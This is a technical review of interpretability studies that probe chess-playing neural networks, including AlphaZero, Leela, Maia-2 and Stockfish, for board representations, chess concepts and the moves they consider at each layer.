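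Davis and colleagues got much worse results from autoencoders on their 12-layer chess network. Probes trained on the autoencoder's features did best at layer 10, and even there only matched an ordinary linear probe at layer 3. At most layers, they did worse than a linear probe on the token and position vectors that enter the first layer. Davis and colleagues think this is because the autoencoder combines unrelated facts into single features. But that shouldn't stop a linear probe that uses all the features, because the autoencoder's reconstruction of x is a linear function of them. It seems more likely that the autoencoder lost information about the board, or that something went wrong in fitting the probes or converting them back to the residual stream.

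### How could a network compute the board?

*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on game records computes the board position. The move notation determines much of the problem a network has to solve, whatever algorithm it learns.

When each move gives a starting and an ending square, the last move in which a square appears usually shows whether it is occupied. Identifying the piece there requires tracing its earlier moves. If a game includes the moves g1f3, f3e5 and e5c6, for example, the network has to follow the piece on c6 back to g1, where a knight started. It might trace one move per layer, or join links between moves that earlier layers have already found. It also needs to handle exceptions. Castling moves a rook although the rook's squares don't appear in the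 move, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that doesn't appear in the move.

In Karvonen's notation, the network has to infer the starting square instead. For "Nc6", it has to track where the knights were and which of them could reach c6. If two knights can legally make the move, the notation adds a letter or number to distinguish them. If one of the two is pinned, the notation adds nothing, so the network has to account for the pin to identify which knight moved. Such cases are rare, and a network could score very well while getting many of them wrong.

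### Other networks and training games

Davis and colleagues tested for a board representation without using a probe. If a network encodes the current position, its activations should be similar when different move orders lead to the same position. They ran 200,000 move sequences through their network and grouped the final activations by position. At every layer, activations within a group were more similar than those from arbitrary pairs of sequences. The difference was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation in early layers and more than 5 in some of the last layers.

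Similar activations for move sequences that reach the same position are weaker evidence of board encoding than they seem. Positions that recur many times come mostly from openings, and the sequences that reach them contain mostly the same moves in a different order. This overlap alone could make their activations similar. A stricter test would compare these sequences with ones that differ by only one move but lead to another position.

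The linear probe weights for a piece such as a white knight were close to the sum of the weights from two separate probes, one for "knight" and one for "white". The network therefore seems to encode a piece's type and colour partly as separate facts.

Balogh and Jelasity measured how the result depends on the training games. The table covers their six networks trained only to predict the next token, with probes on the last of 12 layers.

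| Training games | All squares | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0% | 91.8% |

More games made the board easier to decode, whether the moves were random or sensible. The probes became worse at locating pieces as games went on, but their overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty.

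Balogh and Jelasity's best probe in this table gets an average of 1.9 squares wrong per board, about seven times as many as Karvonen's best, so they are being generous when they describe their accuracies as comparable to Karvonen's. The choice of layer probably explains part of the gap, since Karvonen and Davis et al. both found that the board was easiest to read well before the last layer. By the last layer, a network may have replaced some of its information about the board with information about its next move.

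The last layer has enough space to encode the board. When Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on the Lichess games to predict the next token and the board together, its probe got essentially every square right. The network's next-token predictions did not improve, which is one of several reasons they doubt that networks use the board a probe extracts.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, also trained networks to output the board directly, but scored them more strictly. A prediction counts only if all 64 squares are correct, along with whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. Karvonen doesn't report a score for whole boards.

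Walker and Lyons tested networks on human games and on games of random legal moves. At about 3 and 8 million parameters, a transformer did much worse than recurrent networks, which update a single running state after each move. By 18 million parameters, accuracy on human games had largely levelled off for all the designs. On random games cut to the same lengths, the designs still differed at about 43 million. High accuracy on human games can therefore hide errors in tracking the pieces, because familiar openings and piece arrangements make the board easier to guess. Testing Karvonen's board probes on random games would show how much they benefit from these familiar patterns.

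### General-purpose language models

Karvonen began training chess networks partly because OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play at a rating of about 1800. Encoding the board internally is different from being able to describe it when asked, and several studies from 2025 tested only what models write.

*ChessArena* (2025) had models play "blindfold", seeing only the moves, and then write out the position. Models that answered without reasoning first could barely do this. Of the reasoning models, only OpenAI's o3 did well. Many answers even got the turn number wrong. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), Harang and colleagues compared the legal moves in a model's predicted position with those in the true position. They tested outputs because probes depend on one particular model's activations.

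*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B made no meaningful progress in chess training unless the prompt listed the legal moves. Those prompts included the current board, so the result concerns knowledge of the rules, not the ability to track pieces.

None of these studies trained a board-state probe, so they neither replicate nor contradict Karvonen's findings. A model might have the whole board in its activations and still fail to write it in the required format. Conversely, a reasoning model can update the position in writing after every move, and might never have the complete board in its activations at any single token. The models are also more than a year old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

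An open-weight model could be tested directly with the same probes, using an untrained copy for comparison. Karvonen trained GPT-2 further on an equal mix of web text and chess games, producing a possible intermediate case that learned to play chess and could still write plausible text. Probing the model would show whether a network encodes the board in the same way when chess is only part of what it has learned.

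## What do probes find in networks that are given the board?

AlphaZero, Leela, Maia-2 and Stockfish already receive the board as input, so researchers probe them for derived concepts instead of piece placement. McGrath and colleagues began this approach in chess. They define a concept as any function that takes AlphaZero's input and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another returns that player's pawn count minus the opponent's. Some concepts, such as material balance, are easy to compute from the input, so each concept needs its own baseline.

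### Probing AlphaZero at every layer and stage of training

The AlphaZero network in this study has 20 layers and trained for a million steps on games against itself. It is a convolutional network, so each operation updates a square's activations using only that square and its neighbours. In play, AlphaZero combines the network with a search that tries out moves, but the probes are applied only to the network.

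McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation function. That function adds up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features, and each score can serve as a label. They programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and whether a player can capture the opposing queen.

For every concept, layer and saved version of the network, they fitted a linear probe that minimises

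(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ|wᵢ| + |b|)

Here zₙ is the layer's activation vector for position n, cₙ is the true value of the concept, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. Its strength λ was 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01, whichever worked best on separate validation positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output first passes through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.01 or 0.1.

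The score for numerical concepts is r², the share of variation the probe explains. Yes-or-no concepts have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and their score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy counts as 0.8. On both scales, a probe that has learned nothing scores about zero.

McGrath and colleagues plot the scores for each concept on a grid of layers against training steps, which they call a what-when-where plot. They point out in the 2022 version of the paper that the grid already contains two baselines, because layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is a network with random weights. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere, as expected. All the networks received the same positions from human games, so differences within a grid can't come from differences in the data.

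### What appeared, and when

For many concepts, the score is low on the raw input and on the random network, and stays low until about 32,000 training steps. After that it rises quickly over the early layers and levels off by about layer 10. A second training run from different random weights gave very similar plots. The main patterns in the trained network are:

| Concept | Score across the layers |
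|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Being in check; being able to capture the queen | Rises over the early layers |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Own pawns on squares of the same colour as one's only bishop | Low everywhere |

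(Imbalance is a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops.)

The rise for captures is gradual partly because convolutions pass information only between neighbouring squares, so a layer near the input can't connect a bishop on a1 with a queen on h8. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into simpler parts without using labels, they found a part that tracked diagonal moves, but at the first layer it covered only moves of up to three squares. A probe at that depth can detect a threat to the queen from nearby but not from across the board.

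A mate threat exists when the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. McGrath and colleagues take the probe's success as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead for the opponent. This is a modest form of look-ahead, since the label depends only on the current board with the turn passed to the opponent.

They also reversed the procedure and used the concepts to predict the output of AlphaZero's value head:

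v = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is a list of concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the conventional piece values after about 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material mattered early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, around the time when probes began to find them. This agreement in timing makes it more plausible that the concepts are relevant to the network's play, although it is still a correlation.

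Games between versions of AlphaZero support the same conclusion. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed them before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, which Kramnik thought had only a crude understanding of material.

### Why do some concepts fade in later layers?

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the scores for threats and imbalance fall because later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or may hold it in a non-linear form. The sparsity penalty could also explain the fall. If later layers spread the same information over more activations, a probe would need more weights to read it, and the penalty could prevent the probe from using them.

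An experiment by Pálsson and Björnsson shows that a linear probe can become less accurate even when the network still holds the information. They trained a network to compress the board from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. As training went on, linear probes on the 32 numbers became less accurate at telling whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction showed that the 32 numbers still contained this information. The accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers matched that of the reconstruction much more closely.

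*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports up to 85% accuracy on human concepts in a transformer's early layers and lower accuracy in deeper ones. The paper concludes that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". That may be true, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show it, because the network may instead have discarded or re-encoded the information.

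### What the AlphaZero probes leave uncertain

Most of the concepts with low scores involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty lowers these scores, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe has to spread its weights over more squares. Some of these concepts are also hard to compute. In the last row of the table, a pawn on a light square counts only if the bishop is also on a light square, so the probe can't just add up pawns. A low score could mean that the network never does this calculation, or that the penalty keeps the probe from finding the result.

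The penalty can also lower the score for a concept that the network represents fully. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one per square, each active when the opposing queen can be captured on that square. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest.

Stockfish's scores combine facts with judgements. The threats score, for example, depends on which threats exist and on how much Stockfish's programmers thought each was worth. A low r² could therefore mean that the network doesn't compute the threats or that it weights them differently.

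The probe's largest errors on Stockfish's total score show such a difference. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of the 30,000 test positions, or about 15. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. McGrath and colleagues examined this combination of concept, layer and training step first, which makes it less likely that they selected a lucky example.

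McGrath and colleagues say there is no value of r² at which a concept definitely counts as represented. They also warn that the network may hold something that merely correlates with the concept. Testing on held-out positions can show that the correlation carries over to new games, but not whether the network computes the concept itself or the correlate. Changing the position to separate the two is difficult because concepts are entangled. For instance, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

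Concept probes can also find only concepts that people have thought to label. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the plateau after layer 10 means their list covers only what the earlier layers do. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* instead searches the network, without labels, for concepts missing from human chess knowledge.

### One network at eleven skill levels

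Maia-2 takes as input the rating of the player it imitates, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so it can imitate a beginner or an expert in the same position. *Playing Dumb* tests whether concepts become harder to decode when the network imitates a weaker player.

The researchers collected 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move at some higher one. In 93.6% of these, the weaker move fails to deal with at least one of their 172 concepts. Of the concepts, 128 concern single squares, two for each square of the board. One is true if the opponent has a piece on that square and the player to move attacks it more times than the opponent defends it. The other reverses the roles. The remaining 44 include forks, pins, open files and danger to the king.

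For each concept, they gathered up to 5,000 positions where it was true and the same number where it was false. They used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. After each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks, they averaged the eight tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate sparse linear probe for each combination of concept, block and rating, on the same positions each time.

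Mean probe accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 ratings was 0.57 percentage points. Even if that variation were a steady decline from the highest rating to the lowest, accuracy would fall by less than two points in total. On the blunder positions, however, the network's rate of choosing the best move ranges from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999.

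Stable accuracy has a weakness as evidence, because each rating had its own probes. Suppose that an activation vector has two numbers, and that the network marks a threat with the first at high ratings and with the second at low ratings:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Low rating | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Probes fitted separately at each rating are always right, so accuracy stays the same even though the encoding has changed completely. A probe trained at the high rating uses only the first number, which is always zero at the low rating, so it does no better than chance there. More generally, if changing the rating multiplies every activation vector by an invertible matrix R, a new probe can undo R and get the same scores. Testing the old probe without refitting shows whether the information is still in the same directions.

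This is relevant to Maia-2's play because its policy head is a single linear layer with the same weights at every rating. If threats had moved to new directions, the head might misread them, which could explain the blunders. The researchers therefore tested every probe at every other rating:

| Probe trained at | Tested at | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rating | The same rating | 96.0% | 95.9% |
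| Each rating | The other ratings, on average | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Highest rating | Lowest rating | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Lowest rating | Highest rating | 94.7% | 94.3% |

On average, a probe loses less than half a point of accuracy when it is used at a different rating without refitting. The loss grows with the distance between ratings, and probes fitted at the highest rating make about 70% more errors at the lowest rating than probes make at their own. The directions shift a little, but most of what a probe learns at one rating holds at the others. *Playing Dumb* concludes that weaker play comes from using the concepts differently, and supports this by retraining the output layer.

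### How much of the 96% comes from piece placement?

*Playing Dumb* reports no input baseline, random-network baseline or control task for these probes. Without these, the natural comparison is the 50% that guessing would score on balanced data, which is much too low for the square concepts.

The concept for a threat to an opposing piece on e4 can be true only if the opponent has a piece there. A probe that checks only for that piece is therefore right on every positive example and wrong only on negative examples where an opposing piece stands on e4. If the opponent has 12 pieces, an average square holds one 19% of the time. With negative examples from ordinary positions, the probe would be wrong on about 19% of them, or 9% of the balanced dataset. Its average accuracy would be about 91% with no information about attackers or defenders, and a linear probe on the raw input needs only one weight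 per type of piece to reach it.

The same reasoning applies to threats against the mover's own pieces, so it covers three quarters of the concepts. If probe accuracy on these concepts is close to the overall mean of 96%, the probes close a little over half of the gap between 91% and 100%. Some of that gain could also come from the raw input, since attacks are more likely on some squares than on others. An input baseline would measure this, and a random-network baseline would show how much of the rest depends on training.

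The comparison between ratings is more robust, because the floor is the same for all of them. If the network lost all information about attackers and defenders at low ratings, accuracy on these concepts would fall by about five points, which is more than the measured spread between ratings. But the design of Maia-2 makes some stability likely. A convolutional encoder processes the board before the rating has any effect, and the rating then enters only through the attention modules of the two blocks. The residual stream can therefore carry what the encoder computed at every rating. Probing the encoder's output would show how many of the concepts are present before the rating enters.

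The concepts that probes can decode can stay stable while the computation that selects a move changes. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a later network in the same series with eight layers and one token per square. Litman removed each attention head's output in turn, measured how much a move's score changed, and used those changes to calculate the average depth of the heads that mattered. When the input rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by just over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It also moved deeper for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises, so greater confidence in the move can't fully explain the shift.

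### Stockfish and different baselines

Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of the hand-written formula. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the network in Stockfish 14.1 for the formula's own concepts, using 100,000 positions. Every concept scored higher when probed after the first hidden layer than when probed at the input. The score improved most, more than fourfold, for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win. It improved least for "space", where it hardly changed.

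They interpret the increase as evidence that the network learns to represent these concepts. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix M, however, and a linear probe v on the result computes

v·(Mx) = (Mᵀv)·x

which is also a linear function of x. Without limits on data or weights, a probe on the input could therefore do at least as well, apart from any benefit from the clipping that the network applies to the layer's output. A likely reason for the improvement is that the input has tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero, because it records each piece's square in combination with the king's. The first layer condenses this into far fewer numbers, which makes a probe easier to fit on 100,000 positions. A layer with random weights also condenses the input, so a random-network baseline would show how much of the gain comes from what the layer has learned.

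Probes for king safety and threats agreed poorly with the formula throughout. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations clearly disagreed and found that the network's was usually more accurate for forks and mating attacks. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king. The low scores here seem to reflect poor labels more than information missing from the network.

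In their later work on Stockfish 15.1, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained six networks, each without one concept, to measure how important each concept was. Each of these networks played 9,000 games against the normal one. Pálsson and Björnsson also used the six networks as a baseline for the probes.

| Concept missing from the training positions | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
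| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes on the normal network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with almost equal accuracy, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much to playing strength. When the network was retrained without examples of a concept, probe accuracy dropped clearly for the queen and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A probe can therefore detect a concept even if the network's training data contained no examples of it.

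Subtracting the accuracy on the retrained network raised the linear probe's correlation with importance from 0.69 to 0.83, and the correlation reached 0.92 with a hidden-layer probe. Pálsson and Björnsson recommend this baseline wherever retraining is practical. But the experiment covered only six concepts, too few to establish which baseline predicts importance best. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and from 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83.

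## How can the moves a network is considering be read out at each layer?

Leela's policy head can serve as a ready-made readout. Applying it to activations from an earlier layer gives a probability for every legal move at that depth, with no need to train a probe. This method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. ("Logit" is the usual name for a score before the softmax.)

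Leaving out constants, the head's dot product of source and target vectors is

score(i → j) = (S m(hᵢ)) · (T m(hⱼ))

where m is a small network that processes each square's vector h separately, and S and T are learned matrices. This is a bilinear probe with A = SᵀT, except that it reads m(h) instead of h and its weights come from training the network to play. The newer network BT4 has the same kind of head, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Not every chess network does. Monroe and colleagues mention Allie, which chooses from 1,968 separate move labels, so its scores aren't tied to pairs of squares in this way.

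### Adjusting for layer normalisation

The lens needs an adjustment before it works on Leela, because of layer normalisation. This operation shifts and rescales a vector x so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies learned scales γ and constants β:

LN(x) = γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

In GPT-2, each module normalises its own copy of the residual stream and leaves the stream alone. The lens then only has to apply the final normalisation and the output stage. Leela normalises the stream itself, twice in every layer:

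h′ = LN(αh + attention output)

next h = LN(αh′ + MLP output)

Here α is a constant, about 2.34. After 15 layers a vector has gone through 30 normalisations, and the policy head was trained on vectors in that form.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapt the lens to the 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They run the rest of the network with every attention and MLP output set to zero, so that only the normalisations act on the vector. They number the layers from 0 to 14, so a vector taken after layer 12 goes through four more normalisations before it reaches the head. At each one, they recompute the mean and standard deviation and keep the scales γ, but set the constants β to zero because these, like the attention and MLP outputs, are contributions from later layers. Keeping β changes the share of puzzles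 solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

### Playing strength and puzzles by layer

The 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a tournament in which each player always made the top move read from a different layer. Each pair of players met in 400 games.

| Moves read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
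| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

Strength rises at every layer, but unevenly. The six layers from 6 to 11 add only 124 points, while the last three add 1,151, or 60% of the total gain. The final layer alone adds 598 points, enough for an expected score of about 97% against the layer before it. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the layers as bots on Lichess, against other bots only. The ratings there followed the same pattern with more noise, rising from 545 to 2099 in blitz.

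They also tested each layer on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A layer solves a puzzle if it finds the principal variation or another move that gives immediate checkmate. The full network solves 88.6%. Early and middle layers solve many of the easy puzzles but few of the hard ones. The last layers bring the largest improvement, especially on hard puzzles.

### How the ranking of moves changes

Leela's candidate moves change from layer to layer, so its steady rise in strength does not come only from growing more confident in a move it settled on early. In a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White wins by moving a knight to g6. From layer 4 to layer 8, however, the top choice is a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen, and its probability peaks at 69.4% in layer 4. The knight move stays below 10% through layer 7 and becomes the top choice at layer 9 with only 14.7%. It then climbs to 53.1% at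 layer 12, drops to 33.2% at layer 13 and finishes at 70.7%.

To measure this more generally, Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final one on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of moves:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the final order is A, B, C and a layer's order is B, A, C, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. In Leela, the median τ is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, when it rises sharply. In GPT-2 language models, it rises almost in a straight line. Counting only moves that reach the top five at some layer gives nearly the same result for Leela, so unlikely moves don't explain its pattern.

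A move's rank can change when other moves' scores change, even if its own score stays the same. Litman avoided this problem in Maia-3 by tracking only a fork's score and recording where it first passed 75% of its final value. That point moved deeper into the network as the input rating rose, which agrees with the results from removing attention heads.

### The same readout in a move-list network

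Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024), applied the logit lens to the 12-layer move-list network of Toshniwal and colleagues. This network scores each of its 77 tokens rather than pairs of squares, and it runs once to choose the starting square and again to choose the destination. The lens therefore shows half a move at a time. In one example, the network is choosing a destination for a bishop on c1, and its eventual choice, e3, is already visible at layer 2.

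In Davis and Sukthankar's analysis of the first 20 tokens of 1,000 Lichess games, the median cosine similarity between a layer's scores and the final scores was 92% by layer 9. They take this as a sign that much of the computation is complete by then, but the top choice often did not settle until the last three layers. They also rated each earlier layer's top choice by dividing its final probability by that of the final top choice. If the final top choice is e3 at 50% and g5 has 30%, a layer whose top choice is g5 scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. By this measure, the early layers' alternatives were usually good.

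This looks like a smoother process than Leela's, but the two studies are hard to compare. Most of the 77 tokens are illegal at any point, so two sets of scores can be very similar just because both rule out the same squares. Kendall's τ in the Leela study covers only legal moves. The 20 tokens also cover only the first ten moves of a game, and many of those positions were also in the network's training data.

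### What would a trained probe add?

Unlike a probe, the logit lens adds no trained weights, so it can't memorise labels or learn to compute them. A probe's result also depends on what it learns to predict. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. It trains a small correction for each layer so that the layer's output matches the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this training penalises the differences between layers that they want to study.

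Training a probe on the winning move would avoid that problem, but the probe could learn from its training puzzles that the solution is often a check or a capture, so it would need the same controls as any other chess probe. The lens has its own input baseline in the first row of the tournament table. At the input, no square's vector contains information from any other square, so the rating of 351 measures how well the head plays using only the contents of two squares for each move. The tournament included no random player, so it is unclear how much better this is than random play.

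A trained probe works better than the lens when the information is present but the head can't read it yet. Litman notes that the lens misses anything stored outside the directions the head reads. If layer 5 marked promising target squares in one direction and the head responded only to another, the lens would miss them, while a probe could learn the right direction. The information may also still be on other squares. Lin and colleagues found that in BT4, the share of the deciding effects on a move's source and target squares approaches 100% only by the last layer. A probe that reads all 64 squares could find the information earlier.

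If the lens ranks a move low in a middle layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network hasn't found it. Some of the disagreement that Kendall's τ measures may arise because the head reads early activations poorly, not because the network's preference changes. When the lens ranks a move far ahead of the others, that is stronger evidence that the network has found it, because the activations must already favour the move in the form the head uses.

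### A winning move that the final layer drops

In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the solution first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces checkmate. The table shows the probabilities of several moves in per cent, where Q is the queen, R a rook, x a capture and + a check.

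| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (wins) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Qxh2+ | 0.5 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Qxg3+ | 1.1 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Rd2 | 41.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qc8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Qd7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
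| Rd7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

The winning move already has the highest probability after layer 0, but this is little evidence of calculation. The queen's four possible captures share 98% of the probability at that layer, and three of them lose. The early layers seem to favour captures by the queen in general. Layer 12 is more informative, because there the winning capture rises to 88.3% while the main alternative falls from 23.3% to 3.3%.

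The last two layers then undo this. Three quiet moves that had almost no support at layer 12 end up with a combined 75%, although Stockfish evaluates each as leaving Black more than four pawns behind. Leela's value head gives Black a 96% chance of losing in the puzzle position. In the position after Qxf1+, the same head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

In another forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice has a probability of 88.0% at layer 10 and still leads with 61.0% at layer 13, but finishes third with 12.1%. The two rook moves that overtake it keep the game about level, so here the network gives up a winning move for a safe one rather than a losing one.

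Forgotten puzzles also appear in the other Leela networks that Sandmann and colleagues tested, which have 10 or 15 layers. But some forgotten puzzles are probably accidents, because the lens gives 15 earlier readings of every puzzle, and a reading can be right for a poor reason, such as the bias towards captures. In one case, only layer 13 ranks the winning pawn check first. The move's probability is 22.9% at layer 7, 0.4% at layer 9, 41.9% at layer 13 and 11.2% at the end.

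### Why does the final layer drop winning moves?

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the dropped moves to a general preference for safe play. They measured it with concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety. For each legal move, they computed how much the move would change the concept's value, then averaged these changes using a layer's move probabilities as weights:

preference = Σ (probability of move) × (change in concept)

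Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opposing king, while later layers give more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the failures, they changed the activations at layer 13 in the direction that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but lost 129 that it had solved before. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that there were about 450 forgotten puzzles, or two fifths of the network's original failures.

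The intervention supports the safety explanation, but it does more than restore moves that earlier layers had found, because the network also solves puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a network that plays more boldly should do better on puzzles whatever the cause of its failures.

Leela's training does not directly favor dropping these moves. The policy head learns to match how often a search visits each move it tries. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the final layer in 77.5% of the puzzles. This is partly a selection effect, because forgotten puzzles are by definition ones that the final layer gets wrong. In whole games, the final layer is a large improvement. It probably shifts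 the network toward more cautious moves, which usually helps but doesn't in these puzzles.

### Competing candidates in BT4

The logit lens shows how candidates rank at each layer but not what supports them. Lin and colleagues studied this in BT4 by approximating every attention module and MLP with a sparse set of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They removed one feature at a time, recorded how much a move's probability changed, and linked the features that mattered into a "reasoning pathway" for that move.

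Their main example is a position where White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. The researchers found features for both facts. Three attention features carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7, and cutting that link lowers the mate's probability to 23.4%. Copying a feature for the rook's protection onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, lowers it to 9.3%.

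Lin and colleagues traced the hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. Taking this pawn off the board raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6%. They think that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which leads the network to overvalue defensive moves. This resembles the safety preference in the older network, but it was found in one position and comes from an early-layer feature, not from a general shift in the last layers.

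They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 of 100 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 of 100 |
| Top two moves close | 8.39% | 15 of 100 |
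| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 of 100 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 of 100 |

Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes candidate moves largely in parallel. The policy head probably accounts for some of this separation, because it uses different vectors to score moves with different squares. The higher overlap between moves that share a starting square fits that explanation.

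## Can a probe read out moves several turns ahead?

A probe can predict the destination square of the third move in a chess puzzle from Leela's activations on the starting position, with 92% accuracy. The logit lens can't do this, because the policy head scores only moves that are legal now. Reading out a later move requires a trained probe, but the probe may partly infer that move from the board and the first move instead of reading it out. No published study appears to have tested how accurate such predictions would be on Leela's puzzles. Researchers have run this kind of test on an image-generating network, where the predictions came within seven points of the probe's score.

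### From the first move to the third

Jenner and colleagues split the prediction into two steps. They start from t₁, the target square of the first move, which Leela's own output supplies, and predict t₃, the target square of the third move:

P(t₃ = y) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here h_y is the activation vector of square y at the chosen layer, U and V are the bilinear probe's two 32-row matrices, and c is a learned constant. A second pair of matrices then predicts s₃, the square that the moving piece starts from:

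P(s₃ = y) = softmax over y of [(U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′]

In the puzzle where White puts a knight on g6, the probe compares all 64 squares with g6 and should choose h4. It then compares all 64 squares with h4 and should choose d4, where the rook stands.

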